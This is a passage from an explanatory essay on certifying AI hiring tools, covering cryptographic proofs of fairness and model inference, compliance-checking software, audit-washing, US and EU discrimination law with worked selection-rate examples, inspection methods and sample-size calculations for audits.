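If she had scored 65 and a recruiter had rejected her anyway, the office could not have produced a valid proof. It also could not have used a stricter rule for her than for the other 1,599 applicants, because all the proofs refer to the same envelope A.

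She still doesn't know how the points work. But if she sues, the court can order the office to open envelope A, and her lawyer will find the rule that gives 20 points for unbroken employment, which may disadvantage women. The office can't replace that rule with one that is easier to defend before the hearing.

The office could also prove a property of the rule itself, for example that every applicant would have had the same result if the software had recorded the opposite sex. This would check the same thing as the matched CVs that Villani and colleagues proposed and, like them, would miss seemingly neutral rules that disadvantage one sex. But it would cover all 1,600 real applicants without giving anyone access to the system.

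### Fair draws and verified software

If 30 applicants are tied for the last 10 interviews, the office might draw lots. A dishonest official could repeat a computer draw thousands or millions of times in a few minutes, until a friend won. Kroll and colleagues would therefore have the software calculate the whole draw from one starting number, the seed, so that anyone with the seed can repeat it. The seed would combine numbers from several sources, such as one the office sealed in advance, one from a public body that publishes random numbers, and one each applicant wrote on the form. The office also has to fix the order of the applicants beforehand, or it could rearrange them to suit the seed.

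The main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which offers permanent residence to 50,000 immigrants a year. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors led the State Department to announce incorrect results. Some applicants also suspect that the department favours particular people, and winners have risked reprisals at home from people who assume they collaborated with the US government. The department can't publish the list of applicants to answer these suspicions, but it could publish sealed envelopes and a proof that the draw was fair.

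Even if the office proves that it ran the software in envelope A, that software may still have bugs. Testing it on 1,600 applications covers only those cases, while formal verification uses logic to prove that a program has some property for every possible input. Airbus has used formal verification for aircraft software.

The warehouse rule is simple enough to check completely. Experience has six possible values (zero to five years), and the licence and unbroken employment have two each, so a computer can try all 24 combinations and confirm that extra experience never lowers a score. Fifty yes-or-no criteria would produce more than a quadrillion combinations, and the programmer would need a logical argument that covers them all. Mathematicians proved in the last century that no method can work for every program. Kroll and colleagues therefore want developers to design software for verification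 from the start, because making it verifiable later is much harder.

### Proving that a trained model is fair

Most hiring tools use a trained model instead of a short list of points. For a small model, the software company can prove the selection rates directly. It seals the model and the applicants' records, then proves what the model decided for each applicant and that the totals satisfy a stated condition. The four-fifths guideline can be written in whole numbers:

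5 × (women selected) × (all men) ≥ 4 × (men selected) × (all women)

For the hiring tool, the left side is 5 × 216 × 1,000 = 1,080,000 and the right side is 4 × 500 × 600 = 1,200,000. The condition is false, so the company could not produce a valid proof. If the tool had selected 240 women, the two sides would be equal, and the company could prove that it met the guideline without revealing any of the four numbers.

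Such proofs are already quick for small models. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) report that proving a small neural network's credit decisions for 1,000 people took 0.87 seconds on a laptop.

Proofs for large models take much longer, because the work grows with both the size of the model and the number of applicants. For a model with 42.5 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the estimated time was 6,227 days, or 115 days with a method that proves only a sample of the decisions. FairZK, a system by Zhang and colleagues, calculates a "fairness score" from the model's parameters and a few statistics about each group, such as average income, so it doesn't need to check individual decisions. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, again on a laptop.

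The score is an upper limit on the gap between two groups' selection rates. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women have five years' unbroken employment. If that record earns a person 20 points, this criterion alone puts men 4 points ahead on average. A neural network passes such differences through several layers, each of which can enlarge them, and FairZK calculates the largest gap that could result.

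The worst-case limit is far above the actual gap. In one test on US income data, the gap between men and women was 0.7 percentage points, or 0.007, while FairZK's limit was 54.79. A gap cannot exceed 100 points, or 1, so the proof ruled out nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are loose and suggest using the score to compare models of the same design. But the score does not always distinguish such models well. In the same test, a model with a gap of 9.5 points scored 56.99, only slightly more than the model with a gap of 0.7. An employer that wants to prove a legally relevant figure would do better to use a small model and prove its decisions directly.

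Other proposals target particular regulators. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes a way to prove aggregate fair-lending figures and cites an earlier project on financial audits under the EU AI Act.

All these proofs concern the model or data that the company sealed. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can pass a test on the audit data but fail it on new data, so the test data should be independent of both the model and its training data.

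### Proving which model produced an answer

Once someone has approved a model, applicants need to know that the employer is using it. Proofs of inference show that a particular sealed model produced a given output from a given input. These proofs have improved quickly for language models, which many employers could use to read CVs.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as the first to prove complete replies efficiently. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, which handles a far larger model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a system that proves long replies on a single graphics processor (GPU).

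| System | What it proves | Largest model | Reported speed | Keeps the model secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One run of a language model | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes | Yes |
| DeepProve (Gailly and colleagues, 2026) | Every token of a reply | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute on one machine | Yes |
| FlashProve (Anthropic, 2026) | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token text | 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them used for each token | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 | Yes |
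| Sable (Solberg, 2026) | Every token of a reply | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

Solberg found that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token. The speeds are not directly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different machines. Part of the gain probably comes from newer hardware and from not keeping the model secret.

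Cost is no longer a serious obstacle to using these proofs in hiring. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it, but a proof for 4,096 tokens, enough for a CV, a job description and a short assessment, costs 6.4 cents. Proofs for all 1,600 applicants would take one GPU about 41 hours and cost about $102. An employer that already waits a week before inviting people to interview could easily run them in that time.

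Keeping the model secret matters more. Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the model, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal it completely. Only 12 hiring rounds of 1,600 applicants each would produce that many. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for auditors and for models whose parameters are already public. FlashProve keeps the parameters secret, and its developers used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, to prove that the protocol is sound. Its default proof covers only one token, but that could be enough for a hiring tool that takes a short CV and outputs "yes" or "no".

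Both systems also require the employer to use a modified version of the model. Ordinary language models use decimal arithmetic whose rounding can vary from one run to the next, so Sable and FlashProve replace it with whole-number arithmetic that always gives the same result. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Some applicants' results could therefore change, so an auditor who had measured the original's selection rates would have to measure them again for the modified version.

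*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving random samples of the computation that the company's servers normally run. The samples catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but they protect individuals much less. With the default settings, a company could alter just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass, even though altering one token is enough to change "yes" to "no". Lowering that tolerance to 10% would make a proof about 6.6 times as expensive, and would still not guarantee that a change to a single token was caught.

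A complete proof of inference also covers only the model's part of the work. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that AI agents, which combine a language model with outside tools, can receive false information from those tools. If a hiring agent looks up a forklift licence in a database, the proof can show that the model rejected the applicant after reading "no licence found", but not that anyone searched the database.

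Proofs about training are less advanced than proofs about inference. They would be useful under the EU AI Act, whose data requirements apply before a model makes any decisions. A company might prove that it trained the model only on the dataset described in its documentation. According to a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving training is substantially harder than proving inference, because training takes much longer and often involves randomness. Researchers have done it for decision trees, a simple kind of model, and could also prove that the training had respected a fairness constraint. For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds on models with one to two billion parameters, but this covers the calculations on a single 512-token text, while training a language model involves billions of tokens.

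### Software that checks the documents

Many legal duties, such as the AI Act's requirements for instructions for use and human oversight, don't involve a calculation that anyone could prove. Another group of researchers wants software to check compliance from information about the system. This is less rigorous than a proof but covers more of the law.

In *Compliance Cards*, Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) designed such a system for the AI Act, meant for products with parts from several suppliers. The hiring tool's maker, for instance, might have bought a set of past applications from one company and downloaded a language model from another. Each supplier fills in a standard card about its own part, mostly with yes-or-no answers, and the maker fills in a card about the whole product, including its intended use. A program then applies if-then rules to the cards. One rule might report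 that a recruitment product doesn't comply if the data card doesn't confirm that someone looked for bias.

The suppliers never have to meet, and anyone with all the cards can run the program, including a regulator. The time saved on a single assessment is modest, since the Commission estimated that checking the documents for one kind of high-risk system takes 1 to 2.5 days. But a company that releases a new version every month could save up to 30 days a year. It could also check a dataset before buying it. However, someone has to update the rules when the law changes, and legislators amended the Act only two years after adopting it.

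Marino and Lane (2026) go further in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* and propose software that monitors an AI system throughout its life and repairs it. They call the checking part the Inspector. Despite its name, it has no legal powers, and the company being checked could run it.

The Inspector takes as input everything about the system that could affect compliance, such as its intended use, training data, accuracy, human oversight and activity logs. This information has to be complete and current, and someone must be able to verify what outside suppliers provide. If the Inspector finds no violation, it doesn't need to output anything. Otherwise it has to identify the faulty part and the provision it violates, for example a dataset with too many errors and the paragraph of the Act that limits them. A second program, the Mechanic, then tries to fix the fault, perhaps by cleaning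 the data or retraining the model, and the Inspector checks again. Marino and Lane have published a specification and a plan for measuring performance, but not a working system.

They consider the most serious error to be a false positive, which they define as an unlawful system that the Inspector labels compliant. This can easily happen when facts are missing. If nobody has recorded that recruiters never open the files below the cut-off, the Inspector may conclude from the instructions that a human reviews every rejection. The Mechanic then does nothing, and the company can show a regulator a record of compliance. Outdated information can also lead to false positives.

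Marino and Lane want the Inspector to have high precision, meaning that most of the systems it labels compliant really are. Precision alone can be misleading. Suppose the Inspector checks 1,000 systems, of which 900 are lawful and 100 are not. If it passes all the lawful ones and 10 of the unlawful ones, its precision is 900 out of 910, or 98.9%, but it has missed a tenth of the violations. A regulator should also ask what share of violations the Inspector misses.

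Cryptographic proofs could provide some of the missing trust in suppliers' claims. A supplier could attach a proof of the selection rates in its test instead of typing "yes, we checked for bias" on a card. According to Marino and Lane, verifying suppliers' information without direct access to it is an open problem.

### The right records and the right rule

A proof is only as reliable as the records in the envelope. In the earlier audit example, leaving out 150 rejected applications as incomplete raised the ratio from 0.72 to 0.82. If the company left out the same applications here, it could produce a valid proof that the tool meets the four-fifths guideline.

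The envelopes partly solve this problem. If the company has to publish the list of sealed applications it used, each of the 150 people can see that theirs is missing, and only one of them needs to check and complain. Invented applicants are harder to detect. The company could raise the ratio to exactly 0.80 by adding 40 fictitious women and "selecting" them all, and no real person would be missing from the list. Kroll and colleagues recognised this problem in the visa lottery and pointed to methods from secure electronic voting that could help. A public inspector could also ask the company for evidence that a random sample of the applicants are real people.

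It is harder to establish that the condition in the proof is the one the law imposes. Kroll and colleagues state that verification can't show that a specification is lawful. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, explain that choosing among measures of fairness is a social choice, that some of the most common measures are incompatible, and that US and EU law favour different standards. A proof that a tool meets the four-fifths guideline would not settle a discrimination case in Germany. Lawyers also disagree about how many legal duties anyone could translate into conditions that can be proved.

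Supporters of proof can reply that whenever an employer uses software, somebody chooses a standard, usually without telling anyone. To prove compliance, the employer must first write that standard down precisely. Applicants, regulators and courts can then argue about whether 0.80 is the right threshold, or whether a warehouse worker needs five years' unbroken employment, without also arguing about what the software did.

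## The case against certificates, and how far legal duties can be tested

Every proof or audit needs a stated condition to check. Sceptics doubt that anyone can write such a condition for the most important duties, because courts decide what is lawful after hearing about the particular employer and job. They also fear that certificates would shift blame away from the people who chose a system, and would make some systems that nobody should use look acceptable.

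### Why legal rules are hard to turn into tests

Legislators often choose vague words on purpose, as the legal scholar Smuha (2024) explains in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*. Belgian law lets migrants apply for a residence permit from within the country if "exceptional circumstances" justify it. The law does not list these circumstances, so officials can respond to events that nobody foresaw. A programmer who automated the rule would have to write the list in advance.

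The EU's Court of Justice has criticised this kind of shortcut even in a case that involved no software. An authority had refused protection to someone fleeing an armed conflict because of a single figure, the number of casualties in the area divided by its population. The Court warned that such a test could reduce the protection people need.

Courts can also change their reading of a rule. Under Dutch law, parents who had received too much childcare allowance owed "the entire amount of the recovery". The tax authority read this to mean that parents who could not document part of their costs had to repay the whole year's allowance. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading for years, then abandoned it in October 2019. A program that applied the old reading would have passed a test of legality in 2018 and failed the same test in 2020, although neither the statute nor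 the code had changed.

But another of Smuha's examples supports testing. Idaho set care budgets for disabled adults with a formula that cut a person's budget by $8,095 for an additional neurological impairment and by $5,715 for needing a high level of help with eating. Smuha uses the case to show how meaning gets lost when officials turn law into code. Yet an examiner could have found the fault in an afternoon by increasing one person's needs and seeing the budget fall. Although vague law makes it hard to certify that a system is lawful, a simple test would catch some systems that are clearly wrong.

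### Blame, legitimacy and audit-washing

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that let governments use algorithms as long as a person supervises them. The policies assume that people will notice when an algorithm is wrong, but he found that most research contradicts this. He also argued that the policies protect the officials and companies responsible for a bad system by letting them blame its operator.

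In Detroit, for example, police arrested the wrong man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who had chosen to use the system despite admitting that it was wrong 96% of the time.

Much of Green's argument applies to certificates, although he does not discuss them. If a certified hiring tool turns out to discriminate, each party may have a truthful defence. The employer can point to the certificate, the auditor can say that she checked only the published criteria, and the software company can say that the employer chose the cut-off.

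Safeguards can also make it easier to accept a system that should not be in use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but it let judges consult the scores at sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. Green thinks the court should have barred the scores from sentencing. He also points out that some objections are not about accuracy. People who oppose police facial recognition because it expands surveillance would oppose a perfectly accurate version too, and a certificate of accuracy would make their case harder to win.

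Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu use the term "audit-washing" in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* for cases where a company gets credit for an audit that was too weak to show whether the company obeys the law. Google, for instance, submitted a privacy assessment to the US Federal Trade Commission that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google several times during the period it covered. Some of those cases suggested that Google had broken federal wiretapping law. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, which makes them easier to pass than an audit against outside standards.

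Facebook's civil rights audit had a different weakness, which was that nobody could compel the company to adopt the auditors' proposals. The auditors were outsiders, and their 89-page report in 2020 was severe, so it gave little false assurance. But it also had few consequences. Facebook promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not "every change they call for".

Goodman and Trehu conclude that audits need clear standards and qualified auditors, not that governments should give up on auditing. Their evidence is a good reason to distrust audits against vague criteria, but it doesn't show that an audit against a precise legal duty would fail.

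### Approval before use, and lawsuits afterwards

Green would instead require an institution to justify its choice before it adopts an algorithm. A city personnel office that wanted to use the hiring tool would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the office would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it.

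If the office plans to have recruiters check the scores, it must show that they can. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the tool. The office would also need a plan for monitoring those staff after it adopts the tool.

The office would then publish its justification and could not use the tool until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the procedure they already follow for new regulations, where they publish a draft and respond to comments.

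This would make clear who was responsible for the tool. A council can also ask whether the city should be scoring applicants at all, which few auditors would consider part of their job. But elected bodies can approve unfair systems too, especially when those who lose out are a minority. The council would still need someone to measure the selection rates, so Green's first stage depends on much the same testing as a certificate. The proposal also covers only governments, and no elected body approves the software that a private warehouse company buys.

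For private employers, sceptics would rely mainly on liability. A court can look at the actual job, the people who applied and the cut-off the employer chose, and can award compensation, which no certifier can. Burrows considers traditional civil rights law one of the few tools for holding employers to account until Congress passes laws on AI. Fear of a lawsuit should also encourage employers to test their software, even if no one has defined compliance in advance.

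In practice, employers' fear of liability seems weak. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who founded an audit company, has tried to persuade large employers to commission audits by arguing that they would be liable if a hiring algorithm broke the law. In an AlgorithmWatch interview, *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, she said they "simply don't think they really would be on the hook". She sells audits, so she has a reason to want tougher rules, but her account also describes lost sales.

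The employers may well be right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, point out that victims of human prejudice often get some signal of it, such as a remark at an interview, while victims of discrimination by software get none. Without a signal, applicants may not suspect discrimination, and so don't sue.

US federal policy has also turned against disparate-impact claims. Executive Order 14281 aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", and a June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel would make such claims much harder to win. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), employers can still face these claims and will probably use the department's arguments in their defence. The opinion does not address age discrimination,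 so it does not cover the age claims against Workday.

### Lawful at 0.72, unlawful at 0.85

The legal verdict on the hiring tool can depend heavily on facts outside the software. Suppose the tool selects everyone who has a forklift licence and nobody else. Half of the 1,000 men have one, but only 36% of the 600 women do, so the impact ratio is 0.72. If the employer needs people who can drive a forklift on their first day, the requirement is clearly related to the job and probably necessary. A rejected woman could still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative, such as a short training course for new staff. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, she would lose if the cost or effectiveness of the course were reasonably debatable.

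Suppose a second employer's tool gives points for five years' unbroken employment, and selects 500 of the men and 255 of the women. The ratio is 0.85, above the four-fifths guideline, but 45 more women would have been selected at the men's rate, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If unbroken employment does not predict who does the job well, the employer has no good justification for rewarding it. A court could find this tool unlawful and the first one lawful.

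Courts have ruled the same way in real cases. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because Black candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it had no strong basis for believing that using the results would have made it liable. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones, but the Court still let Black employees who had failed the first written test challenge that test.

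Even correcting the ratio can be illegal. The first employer could raise it from 0.72 to 0.80 by lowering the cut-off for women until 24 more of them passed. But since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cut-offs for men and women on employment-related tests, and a screening score probably counts as such a test. An auditor who certified the new ratio without asking how the employer had reached it would be approving a violation.

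### Why EU law has no fixed threshold

EU discrimination law is even harder to reduce to a number. Wachter and colleagues found that the Court of Justice usually describes an unlawful gap with phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more" women than men. The few figures they found come mostly from cases about part-time workers. The Court accepted evidence of discrimination where women made up 80%, 87% or about 88% of the people a rule disadvantaged. In another case, an adviser to the Court, Advocate General Léger, thought a 60% share would probably be "quite insufficient".

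Women are only 384 of the 884 people the hiring tool rejected, or 43%, so by that measure it looks harmless. But they are also only 37.5% of the applicants, and the Court sometimes compares the proportions of men and women who can satisfy a rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to qualify for protection against unfair dismissal. The Court thought that this gap was not, on its face, large enough to indicate discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. A majority of the House of Lords later found the gap large enough because it had lasted for years, but ruled that the government had been justified in setting the requirement. The hiring tool accepted 50% of men and 36% of women, which is a wider gap, but no EU rule establishes that it is wide enough.

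Which statistics a court will accept is just as uncertain. The Court once rejected figures about part-time workers in Berlin because the rule in question applied to all of Germany, while a German court accepted figures for Bavaria because the rule applied only to Bavarian civil servants. If a software company tests its tool on applications pooled from 300 employers, a court might therefore consider the result irrelevant to any one of them.

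Wachter and colleagues think this flexibility is intentional and mostly good. It lets judges consider how serious the harm is, whether it affects a minority and whether it reflects a longer history of injustice. But they warn that without a common method, companies can choose whichever measure of fairness makes them look best. They propose that courts and companies calculate one standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and that judges remain free to decide what it means.

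The calculation compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the selected ones. For the hiring tool, women are 43% of those rejected and 30% of those selected. The next step is to repeat the comparison among applicants who are alike in some relevant way. Suppose the jobs were divided between a night shift and a day shift:

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
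| Night shift | 450 of 750 (60%) | 144 of 240 (60%) |
| Day shift | 50 of 250 (20%) | 72 of 360 (20%) |
| Both shifts | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 216 of 600 (36%) |

Within each shift, the tool selects men and women at the same rate. The whole gap arises because most women applied for the day shift, which was harder to get. That may clear the employer, but a judge might ask why it scheduled most of the work at night if many women can't work nights because of their children. An auditor can calculate every number in this table, but she can't decide whether splitting the applicants by shift is legally appropriate.

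### Duties that an examiner can check

Discrimination law is the most difficult case. Other duties leave less to argue about, as the table shows for the hiring tool.

| Duty | What an examiner can establish | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants that software is assessing them | Whether every applicant received the message | Whether the wording was clear enough |
| Keep logs | Whether 100 test applications leave 100 complete records | Very little |
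| Follow a published selection rule | Whether rerunning the rule gives the same results | Whether the rule itself is lawful |
| Let a person review and reverse scores | Whether recruiters can do it and how often they do | Whether the review is good enough |
| Avoid unjustified disadvantage to women | The selection rates at a given cut-off | Whether the gap is large enough to matter, and whether the employer can justify it |

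The first three duties suit certification well because two competent examiners should nearly always agree on whether they have been met, and a failure is easy to demonstrate. They also matter to applicants, because a woman who knows that software scored her and can get the record has a much better chance of bringing the kind of lawsuit the sceptics prefer.

Human review looks harder to test, but Green's demand for experiments suggests a way. An examiner could secretly give recruiters 50 applications with scores that are plainly wrong and count how many they correct. If they corrected 45, the employer would have good evidence that its review works, but if they corrected only five, the review would be a formality, even if the written procedure was excellent. No law states how many they have to catch, so the examiner could report the number on a certificate but would have difficulty calling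 it a pass.

A certificate would therefore be more honest if the examiner listed the duties she had checked and, separately, the facts she had measured but not judged. It would appeal less to a buyer who only wants to know whether the tool is legal.

### Should lawmakers define compliance?

O'Neil answers the sceptics by arguing that, for each law, legislators should write explicit rules for what an algorithm must do to comply. She says this is "not a trivial matter but it is doable". They might start with what the Americans with Disabilities Act requires of a hiring algorithm. Auditors would then build tools to test for those rules, and publish their methods and results so that people could object. Companies could use only algorithms that had passed.

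This would deal with much of the audit-washing problem, since a company could no longer choose its own criteria. It would also help honest employers, who can't find out whether a ratio of 0.72 is acceptable until someone sues them.

However, a fixed rule would sometimes give the wrong result. A minimum ratio of 0.80 would ban the tool that selects licensed forklift drivers and allow the one that gives points for unbroken employment. Companies would also have little reason to improve once they reached 0.80. In the US, such a rule might face the Office of Legal Counsel's constitutional objection.

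A threshold works better if crossing it triggers further scrutiny instead of a verdict. The EU's 2023 pay transparency directive uses one this way. If a large enough employer reports a gap of at least 5% between men's and women's average pay in any category of workers, and doesn't justify the gap or correct it within six months, it must carry out a pay assessment with the workers' representatives. Under the directive, a 5% gap isn't automatically discrimination, nor is a 4% gap automatically lawful. A similar law for hiring could require employers to justify any tool whose ratio fell below 0.80, and leave courts free to examine tools above it. Auditors could then certify that the ratio was calculated correctly and that the employer had submitted a justification, but not that the justification was good enough.

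### Who fills the gap

If legislators leave the threshold open, someone else has to choose it. Under the EU AI Act, the company selling the tool chooses it, unless a standards committee has already done so.

There are good reasons to prefer the committee. It includes people who understand measurement, and it publishes a draft and takes comments, whereas a company can settle on 0.70 without asking anyone. Legislators can't revise a statute every time testing methods improve. Following a standard is voluntary, and the presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements the standard addresses, so no committee can change discrimination law.

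Critics answer that standards are voluntary mostly in theory. Proving compliance without one costs more and carries more risk, so most companies will treat the standard as the law. National standards bodies vote on European standards, while organisations representing consumers and workers can take part but not vote. People also cannot vote out a technical committee that weakens their rights, as they could a government.

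Standards can also be hard to access because standards bodies usually sell them. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to disclose several harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, to two non-profit organisations. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The ruling improves access to finished standards but does not give anyone a say in writing them.

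A committee can avoid controversy by standardising only procedures, as in EN 18286, but then the company still chooses the threshold. If the committee sets a minimum ratio instead, examiners will have a definite figure to test against, but engineers will have decided how much disadvantage to women is acceptable.

Wachter and colleagues' approach suggests a sensible division of work. Technical committees could specify how to measure: which applicants to count, what "selected" means, and which figures to report at which cut-offs. Legislators and courts would decide how large a gap is acceptable and what can justify it. This would make results from different auditors comparable without giving a private body power over a fundamental right. It would not produce a pass or fail on discrimination, which a technical committee has no authority to give.

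### What a certificate is worth in court

In a lawsuit, a certificate can be evidence that the court weighs alongside the other evidence, create a presumption that the other side has to rebut, or shield its holder from liability.

Providing evidence in court is the most modest role for an audit and the easiest to defend. In *The Inscrutable Code*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) propose this role for audits in British cases against the government. UK public bodies have used at least 55 automated systems, many of them poorly understood, and people often learn of one only after it has gone wrong. A public body whose decision is challenged in court has a "duty of candour", meaning that it must disclose the relevant facts. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards want algorithm audits to become part of that duty so that judges learn how a system works, which may help either side. They also want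 impact assessments before the government deploys or buys a system.

In American hiring cases, a certificate alone would be weak evidence. The Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC plans to rescind, do not accept a test's general reputation or its seller's promotional claims in place of evidence that the test is valid for the job. The study behind a certificate could help an employer if it covered a similar job.

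A presumption of conformity is more powerful. Once the AI Act's rules for hiring tools apply, a company that has followed a harmonised standard can rely on this presumption when a market surveillance authority questions its product. The presumption will be much less useful to an employer in a discrimination case. The employer may have to prove that it did not discriminate, and it can't do that with a declaration the software company signed before the employer advertised the job.

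Full legal protection exists mainly where a public agency has examined a product closely. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a patient injured by a heart catheter could not sue under state law over the safety of its design, because the device had gone through the FDA's premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Court had allowed similar claims over a pacemaker part cleared through the less demanding 510(k) process. The difference in legal protection roughly matches the difference in scrutiny, since the FDA spent about 60 times as long on a premarket approval as on a 510(k) review.

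Title VII also gives a defence to an employer that relies in good faith on a written interpretation or opinion of the EEOC, even if the agency later withdraws it or a court finds it wrong. Only formal documents issued by the agency count, so a private auditor's certificate does not qualify. The medical cases suggest that legislators should require an examination far more thorough than the AI Act's internal control before giving certified hiring tools the same protection.

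## What an inspector can see, and whether a system can behave differently under test

How thoroughly anyone can examine a system depends on the evidence they can get. For the hiring tool, that evidence could be anything from a sales brochure to the trained model and the records of all 1,600 applicants.

### Methods of inspection

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) describes six methods for inspecting social media platforms: code audits, user surveys, scraping, audits through a programming interface (API), "sock puppets" and crowd-sourced audits. An inspector could adapt all six to hiring software. The table adds document review, interviews, tests on the company's data and full internal access.

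| Method | What the inspector could do with the hiring tool | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Read the technical file and the company's own test results | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Interviews | Ask recruiters when they overrule a score | Habits that staff forget or hide |
| Code audit | Read the code, or a plain-English description of each step | Effects that appear only with real applicants |
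| User survey | Ask applicants whether anyone told them about the software | Discrimination that applicants can't see |
| Scraping | Automatically copy the ranked lists that recruiters see on screen | Why the tool ranked people that way |
| API audit | Send in thousands of applications through a software connection and record the scores | Differences between this connection and the product employers use |
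| Sock puppets | Apply under invented identities | Patterns among real applicants |
| Crowd-sourced audit | Collect applications and results from real applicants | People who don't volunteer |
| Tests on the company's data | Recalculate the selection rates from the full records | Records the company left out |
| Full internal access | Examine the trained model and retrain it without certain criteria | How employers use the scores |

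A code audit often reveals little more than interviews with the engineers would, though it sounds like the most thorough method. Discrimination usually emerges when the code runs on real data and people use it, and programmers rarely write it into the code itself. In a large company, few engineers understand the whole system. Code audits work better on small systems. When computer scientists reviewed a program that matches DNA samples in criminal cases, they found an undisclosed function that could wrongly include people whose DNA did not match. An inspector reading the hiring tool's code would soon find the points for unbroken employment if the tool is a short list of points, but if it is a trained model, she would find millions of numbers she could not interpret.

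Inspecting a system from outside can reveal a pattern without revealing its cause. In one study that scraped data on workers for hire, the researchers couldn't see where the workers lived. Clients may reasonably prefer someone nearby, but location is correlated with race in a segregated city, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of location from that of race.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants technical tests to be only one part of an inspection. An inspector could test a hiring tool for a month without learning that recruiters never open the files of applicants who score below the cut-off.

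### Checking one property or searching for an unknown fault

*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) divides external tests into "Bobby" audits, named after the British nickname for a police constable, and "Sherlock" audits.

In a Bobby audit, the inspector checks whether a system follows a precisely stated rule, as a constable checks whether cars are parked legally. For the hiring tool, the rule might be that changing an applicant's sex never changes the result. One pair of applications that differ only in sex but get different results proves a violation, and anyone can repeat the test.

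A Sherlock audit starts without a rule to check. The inspector submits many applications, uses the results to train an imitation of the tool, called a surrogate, and studies it to see what determines the scores. She might discover the points for unbroken employment this way even if she hadn't thought to look for them. But the company can argue in court that its tool doesn't behave like her surrogate, and Le Merrer and colleagues found that no court had yet decided how much weight such evidence deserves. She can mostly avoid this problem by using the surrogate only to find a suspicious criterion, then testing that criterion on the real tool.

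A Bobby audit that finds no violations gives only a statistical guarantee, because nobody can test every possible application. If 300 randomly chosen pairs all satisfy the rule, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar pairs would break it. Among 1,600 applicants, the tool could still treat about 15 differently because of their sex.

Le Merrer and colleagues also warn that Bobby audits often use real people's data, so an auditor without permission may break privacy law. A French judge may then refuse to consider the evidence. An inspector with legal powers mostly avoids this risk.

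### How many cases an inspector needs

Matched pairs don't reveal selection rates among real applicants. To measure those, the inspector needs enough cases to tell a real gap from chance.

Suppose a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men. The inspector wants 95% confidence, meaning that if the rates were really equal she would raise a false alarm only 5% of the time. She also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of cases in each group:

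n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, z₁ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The first bracket squared is about 7.85, so n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, which means the inspector needs about 385 women and 385 men.

| Selection rates | Gap in percentage points | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 20 | 91 |
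| 36% and 50% | 14 | 193 |
| 40% and 50% | 10 | 385 |
| 45% and 50% | 5 | 1,562 |
| 48% and 50% | 2 | 9,804 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. Even the original pool of 1,600 applicants is far too small to detect a two-point gap reliably.

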